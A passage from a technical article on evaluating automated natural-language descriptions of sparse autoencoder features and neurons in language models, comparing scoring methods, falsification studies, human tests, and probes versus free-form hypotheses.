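p(s | h₁, …, hₖ) = Σⱼ wⱼ p(s | hⱼ).

Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 snippets, 50 about percentages and 50 containing Korean surnames. With the same idealised scorer as before, "percentages" alone gains an average of 1.45 nats, because it scores badly on the surname snippets. An equal mixture of the two correct descriptions gains 4.50 nats, the same as a single correct description gains for a feature with one meaning.

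Adding useless descriptions to the list also lowers the score. If one description is correct for all 100 snippets and four others are useless, giving all five equal weight reduces the gain from 4.50 to 2.90 nats. Under the best-of-five rule, the four useless descriptions would not affect the gain. The weights need to come from text outside the final scoring set, for the same reason as the descriptions do.

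PRISM also measures how varied a feature's meanings are, by the average similarity between its five descriptions. Seven people rated eight features on the same scale, and their ratings mostly agreed with the automatic ones. For one neuron with mixed meanings, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's was 0.38. Eight features are too few to say much about the method's reliability, but the human task was sensible, because the participants labelled the clusters themselves before rating them.

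### Attempts at falsification

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) was the first careful audit of automated descriptions, and it came soon after the descriptions themselves. It turned each of OpenAI's descriptions into two testable claims. The first was that the neuron fires on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. In this test, about a third of the fitting texts failed to activate their neurons. The second was that the neuron plays a causal role in how the model handles the concept, so intervening on the neuron should change the model's behavior. Such interventions had little or no effect of this kind, even for the highest-confidence descriptions.

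Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, argue that existing descriptions are too broad and neglect multiple meanings. To find better counterexamples, they search for non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. They also propose a structured format that divides a description into components. This makes the description easier to repair, since a counterexample can refute one component without refuting the others.

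How similarity is measured determines which mistakes in a description a similar sentence can expose. Sentences on the same topic are good at showing that "sports news" is too broad for a feature that fires only on injury reports. They are less likely to refute a description that names the right topic when the feature actually depends on a comma.

Some errors can't be exposed by testing on more natural text. If a cue word always accompanies a certain kind of text in the corpus, the two predict the same activations, and a description that names the wrong one can still get a good log-probability score. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, study this problem for features that supposedly detect reasoning. Their theoretical analysis suggests that training an SAE to use few active units can favour stable cues over the varied content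 of the reasoning itself. They test for this by injecting tokens into text and by having a language model search for counterexamples. If inserting "therefore" into a recipe made a "reasoning" feature fire, that would be evidence against the description, however well it had scored on held-out text. Such artificial texts are useful because they separate the cue from the kind of text it accompanies in the corpus.

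### Human readers and a near-chance result

A description that works for a scoring model might still be useless to people, which was the worry about Transluce's fine-tuned simulator. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving three people descriptions of 50 SAE features each. For each feature, they saw two texts with similar content, one that strongly activated the feature and one that left it at zero, and picked the text that the description fitted better. They didn't know which method had produced each description. Guessing would get 25 of 50 right on average.

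| Source of the descriptions | Average number correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 |
| Claude | 40.67 |
| GPT | 37.33 |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 |
| Neuronpedia's default | 31.00 |

The better descriptions clearly helped people with a task that a vague topic label shouldn't be enough to solve. The order of the top scores is less certain. With 50 features, a score near 43 has a standard error of about 2.4, so the three-point lead over Claude could be due to chance. At the low end, if the three people tended to err on the same features, Neuronpedia's default descriptions scored less than two standard errors above guessing.

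SAEExplainer is a language model that reads a feature's direction and writes a description. He and colleagues trained it to prefer descriptions from which another model could write strongly activating texts. This reward resembles precision, because a narrow description can receive the full reward. In one ablation, choosing from ten candidates instead of two made the generated texts activate features more reliably, but the descriptions became worse at predicting the effects of steering. They think that selecting for strong activation narrows the meaning. The human test wouldn't necessarily reveal this, since its positive texts all activated the feature strongly.

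The test also checks an automatic score, generative accuracy, which is the share of ten texts written from a description that activate the feature to at least half its highest recorded activation. He and colleagues compared the methods on two layers of each of three models. In five of the six cases, SAEExplainer had the highest generative accuracy, followed by Claude and then GPT-5. In the sixth, layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, GPT-5 came fourth, behind Neuronpedia's default. The human ranking matches the order in the other five cases except for the bottom two methods, which were less than a point apart in the human test. This is good evidence that generative accuracy tracks usefulness to people across methods, but weaker evidence that it can pick the better of two descriptions of one feature.

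A small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 had very different results. Three methods were each used to write one description for each of 40 random features from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B, and the descriptions were scored with fuzzing, detection and embeddings. Average fuzzing and detection scores were close to chance for all three methods. On the embedding test, the descriptions were barely more similar to activating snippets than to other snippets, and for about 40 per cent of features they were less similar.

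One study of 40 features is weak evidence compared with Paulo and colleagues' work on thousands. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that 40 per cent runs from about 25 to 55 per cent, which is compatible with pure chance but also with a modest real effect. The study covers one layer of one model. Its descriptions were based on only the five strongest examples and tested on the next ten, which often had different content. For one feature, the top three texts were about selling on the website Redbubble, while lower ones included a software release note and an article about an Indian bandit. Failure on such a feature could be due to the description, the scorer, or the lack of a common theme to describe.

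The last possibility deserves more attention. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) tested whether the tokens that a feature promotes form a coherent group. In two Gemma 2 models, only about a quarter of the features per layer passed on average. The thresholds are partly a matter of choice, and a feature for a broad topic could fail even though it is easy to describe. But some of the features that failed may mainly direct the model's attention from one token to another, and a low score could then be correct for any description of their subject matter.

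## What free-form hypotheses add to fixed labels, and what they cost

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can label some examples and train a probe, which is simpler than scoring descriptions. Free-form hypotheses are worth the extra work only if they do something fixed labels can't. They might name a concept that nobody had listed, draw a finer distinction than the labels allow, or let a researcher test a new idea without labelling new data. Their drawbacks are that the result can depend on how someone worded the hypothesis, scores are hard to compare between features, and every new hypothesis takes more computation. There is also no complete list of hypotheses, so their probabilities can't be made to add up to one.

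### Detecting a described concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting a concept specified by a written description. It used 500 descriptions of SAE units for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each description, GPT-4o mini wrote positive examples by working the concept into replies to ordinary instructions. The negative examples were the Gemma model's normal replies to other instructions. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples, including a few hard negatives that use a related word in a sense the description doesn't cover.

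Difference-in-means, one of the simplest methods, computes

w = (mean of h over positive examples) − (mean of h over negative examples),

where h is the activation vector at a token, and scores a new token by the dot product h·w. A linear probe learns its direction from the same labels. For prompting, a language model reads the text and the description and rates the concept's presence as 0, 1 or 2. The table gives the average AUROC over the four layers.

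| Method | Uses labelled examples of the concept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | yes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | yes | 0.940 |
| Prompting | no | 0.929 |
| SAE unit that does best on the training examples | yes | 0.917 |
| Word counts | yes | 0.914 |
| SAE unit that the description came from | no | 0.695 |

Without any labelled examples, prompting came within 0.013 AUROC of the best method, which is good evidence that a written hypothesis can replace new labels. However, the test favours prompting because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts from the same description that the judge reads. The texts are also easy to classify by vocabulary, since word counts alone reach an AUROC of 0.914. A high AUROC on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside the model.

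The bottom row matters most for free-form descriptions because it tests the SAE unit that each description is supposed to describe. That unit often fails to separate texts that fit the description from texts that don't. Using the training examples to pick a different unit raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAE usually contained a much better detector of the concept. Wu and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the descriptions, which tend to concern single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The result is evidence against automated descriptions at least as much as against SAEs.

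Later work has further narrowed the gap to labelled directions. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a dictionary of regions in activation space, built from about a thousandth of the text the SAE needed. The dictionary scored 0.937 in layer 20 of the smaller model, where difference-in-means had scored 0.946. But the method also used the labelled training examples to choose a region for each concept, so the result doesn't show that an unsupervised dictionary can work without labels.

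Rare concepts are harder for every method. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, so that about 1 per cent of the texts contained the concept. Most SAE features fire even more rarely than that. In layer 10 of the smaller model, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for difference-in-means and from 0.85 to 0.44 for prompting. A judge that can give only three ratings can barely rank thousands of negatives, which may explain why prompting fell further.

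Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, tested a free-form question on activations instead of text. They gave an Activation Oracle the average activation of a reply, asked "Does this text involve [concept]?", and took the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No". This is the yes/no form of score B with an activation in place of the snippet. For comparison, an agent wrote 25 minimal-pair sentences for each concept and built a difference-in-means direction from them. On ten AxBench concepts, AUROC was 0.877 for the oracle and 0.892 for the direction. Against hard negatives alone, AUROC fell to 0.756 for the oracle and 0.856 for the direction.

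Balasubramanian and Feizi take this as a sign that the oracle relies partly on surface cues. The evidence is thin, with only 48 hard negatives across the ten concepts. The oracle was also limited to an average over the reply, while the direction used the highest-scoring token, which helps when a concept appears only briefly.

### The model's answer against a probe

AxBench's texts and labels both come from language models. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, used sentences from company reports and news articles that three experts had labelled for environmental, social and governance (ESG) content. They used 2,000 sentences for each of the three categories. Some sentences contain misleading keywords, such as "green" in a sentence about traffic lights.

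They asked four open models, from 8 to 31 billion parameters, whether each sentence fitted a definition of the pillar, and scored the answer by

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

With 1,000 training sentences and 500 test sentences, linear probes trained on the same models' activations beat the models' own answers in all twelve combinations of model and pillar. The probes led by an average of 6.1 percentage points in accuracy and 0.046 in AUROC, and the accuracy difference was statistically significant in nine of the twelve combinations.

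A third method derived "concept vectors" from a non-linear predictor trained on the same labels, then scored a sentence by its cosine similarity to them. These vectors did worse than the probe on every pillar. Even the best single vector was less accurate than the probe in all twelve combinations, by 4.3 points on average, though only five of these differences were significant.

Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information missing from the models' answers. The labels are a simpler explanation for much of the gap. The probe learned the experts' criteria from 1,000 of their judgements, while the model had only a short definition. A classifier trained on the same kind of labels, but using word counts instead of activations, reached an accuracy of 0.865 on the social pillar and 0.856 on governance, compared with 0.836 and 0.842 for the best of the models' own answers.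 One could separate the two explanations by adding some labelled sentences to the model's prompt and measuring how much of the gap remains.

The probe doesn't need many labelled sentences to match the model's own answer. With 100 it did so in eight of the twelve combinations, and with 250 it did so in eleven.

### From a description back to a label

A written concept can also become a labelled dataset. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) did this for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in *What are They Thinking?*. They wrote a definition of each concept and collected 30,000 short passages from old books to serve as templates. GPT-4o then wrote two passages for each template it used, one with the concept and one without, and kept the template's sentence structure in both. In one pair, Jake announces that he wants a million followers, and Sarah posts that her followers need to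 see something.

The generated passages don't always match their intended labels, so the researchers had GPT-4o relabel them all. They refined the prompt until GPT-4o's labels matched people's on more than 90 per cent of at least 360 examples. They kept only the pairs whose members got opposite labels, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept.

Anyone can reuse these datasets to train a probe on another model. A middle-layer probe for ambition was 91 per cent accurate on Llama 3 8B and 89 per cent accurate on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which has about a sixteenth as many parameters. Accuracy fell to about 50 per cent when the experimenters randomised the training labels or the activations. But a probe on the average of Llama's input vectors, before any layer had processed them, was 87 per cent accurate. The choice of words evidently still revealed the label, even though the sentence structure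 was matched. The test examples also came from the same generator as the training examples, so accuracy on ordinary text may be lower.

This method lets a researcher choose any concept but fixes its meaning at the start. If the definition of ambition leaves out ambition for one's children, the dataset will probably leave it out too, and the probe can do well on the test set without anyone noticing the omission. A good probe also shows only that the concept can be read from the model's activations, not that a particular feature represents it. To test a feature, a researcher could count the pairs in which it fires on the positive example but not the negative one.

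*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) presents a zero-shot probe that needs no dataset. It uses the model's internal vector for a class name as the direction for that class. Trying a new label therefore takes very little work, but the method suits concepts that have a short name, such as "envy", rather than ones that need a longer description, such as "decimal numbers that give a percentage".

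### Sarcastic praise by both routes

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports finding a feature for sycophantic praise and another for sarcastic praise in Claude 3 Sonnet, in a passage that Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The following case and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose a feature for sarcastic praise fires on 100 of 10,000 held-out comments, such as "Great job, genius, you broke it again". Annotators have labelled every comment positive, negative or neutral. They labelled 60 of the 100 comments negative, 35 positive because the words are kind, and 5 neutral. "Negative" is the label that best matches the feature, but the feature fires on only 60 of the 2,000 negative comments in the corpus. A probe on the model's whole activation vector might predict the three labels almost perfectly without revealing anything about this feature.

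The researcher then reads activating comments from a separate writing set and writes four hypotheses. The table shows the scores that the idealised scorer from the "stop" example gives to these four and to the three labels, which are also treated as hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Comments that fit | Activating comments that fit | Average gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: neutral | 5,000 | 5 | −2.16 |
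| Label: positive | 3,000 | 35 | −1.10 |
| Label: negative | 2,000 | 60 | −0.01 |
| "exaggerated enthusiasm" | 600 | 70 | 1.21 |
| "praise" | 1,500 | 96 | 1.64 |
| "sarcasm" | 300 | 100 | 3.40 |
| "sarcastic praise" | 120 | 96 | 4.05 |

The best label scores no higher than the baseline description, while all four written hypotheses score higher than the baseline. "Sarcastic praise" scores 0.65 nats higher than "sarcasm", about five times the standard error of the difference. It misses four comments that contain sarcastic thanks but no praise. The researcher might therefore try a slightly broader description next and score it on fresh comments.

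The open route finds more here because no combination of the three labels can single out sarcastic praise, which is positive in wording but negative in intent. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar problem for concepts with many subcategories, such as animals. A method that had found only mammals could still pass a yes/no test for animals, so the paper also measures how much of a concept's range a method covers.

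Fixed labels are better suited to counting a concept that someone has already identified. If a company wants to know what share of a million messages is negative, the existing labels define the answer, and a probe can process each message with almost no extra computation. Sarcastic praise can also become a label once someone has found the concept and the company wants to count it. At the price Wu and colleagues report, less than $0.00006 per example, generating 144 training examples would cost under a cent, though checking that they are sarcastic would cost more.

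### What the extra freedom costs

Prompt wording affects both routes. Hazenoot and colleagues placed each governance sentence in seven different prompts, from the bare sentence to a full definition of the concept. Accuracy varied by 7 to 9 points for the concept vectors, 3 to 5 points for probes on the last token, and at most 2.4 points for probes on the average of all tokens. The concept vectors were the most sensitive to the prompt even though they also used labels, so labels alone don't seem to prevent this sensitivity. Training a probe on labels may still reduce it, since the probe can learn to ignore whatever the prompt adds to every sentence.

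*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested how much the wording of a feature description affects its score. A language model wrote three paraphrases of each description, and a scorer rated all four versions on the same held-out text. The scores were fairly stable. According to the paper, the test may overstate this stability, because the paraphrasing model and the scorer may share biases about which phrases are equivalent. Paraphrases written by people could be a harder test. Log-probability scores may also be more sensitive to wording than yes/no judgements, because they depend on exact token probabilities.

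A more basic problem is that written hypotheses overlap, and the right one may not be among them. A probe's probabilities can sensibly add up to one because annotators gave every comment exactly one of the three sentiment labels. Suppose the researcher had thought only of "praise" and "exaggerated enthusiasm". "Praise" leads by 0.43 nats per comment, so ten typical comments favour it by 77 to 1. If the two probabilities had to add up to one, "praise" would get about 98.7 per cent, even though 1,404 of the 1,500 comments that fit it don't activate the feature.

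The gain is again limited to 4.61 nats. "Praise" achieves 36 per cent of that limit and "sarcastic praise" 88 per cent. Reporting this share would alert readers that a better description than "praise" may exist, and would make features with different firing rates somewhat easier to compare. But a low share can also reflect the scorer's limitations, because a real scorer won't reach the limit even with a perfect description, and it will come closer on subjects it handles well.

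Surprisal scoring needs another 200 passes through the scorer for each new hypothesis, while a trained probe adds one dot product to a pass that the model under study makes anyway. Training the ESG probes took a median of 43 minutes per model and pillar on three to five consumer graphics cards. Producing the labels took more work, because people had to read 2,000 sentences per pillar.

### Known and unknown concepts

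Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the disappointing results for SAEs come from tasks in which the concept is an input, such as those in AxBench. Another example is an earlier study with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers on SAE units did no better in that study than classifiers on the original activations, as one would expect, because an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations. The good results come from tasks in which the concept is the output, such as finding out what makes people click on headlines.

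The argument fits the evidence, though Peng and Movva also developed HypotheSAEs, one of their two main examples of success. The argument applies to free-form hypotheses in general. Even the comparison in which LatentQA's verbalizer beat linear probes didn't test discovery, because it gave each probe the question in advance.

Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiments include an open-ended task and one with fixed labels. In the first, which was to find a secret word, the Activation Oracle identified the word or a close relative in 80 per cent of cases. Their own system, which retrieves texts with similar activations and has a language model read them, did so in 73 per cent, and an SAE-based method in 51 per cent. A probe would have needed a list of candidate words. In the second task, the methods had to identify whether a fine-tuned model assumed the user was male or female. A direction built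 from contrasting sentences gave the correct answer 94 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the oracle and 72 per cent for the SAE.

Open methods can still miss concepts that their data don't cover. When Balasubramanian and Feizi used their system to find the main concepts in summaries of US congressional bills, it did poorly at first because its collection contained few legal texts. Adding a small set of legal documents fixed the problem without retraining. With a fixed label set, someone would have had to notice which labels were missing, but here it was enough to know that the collection had too little legal text.
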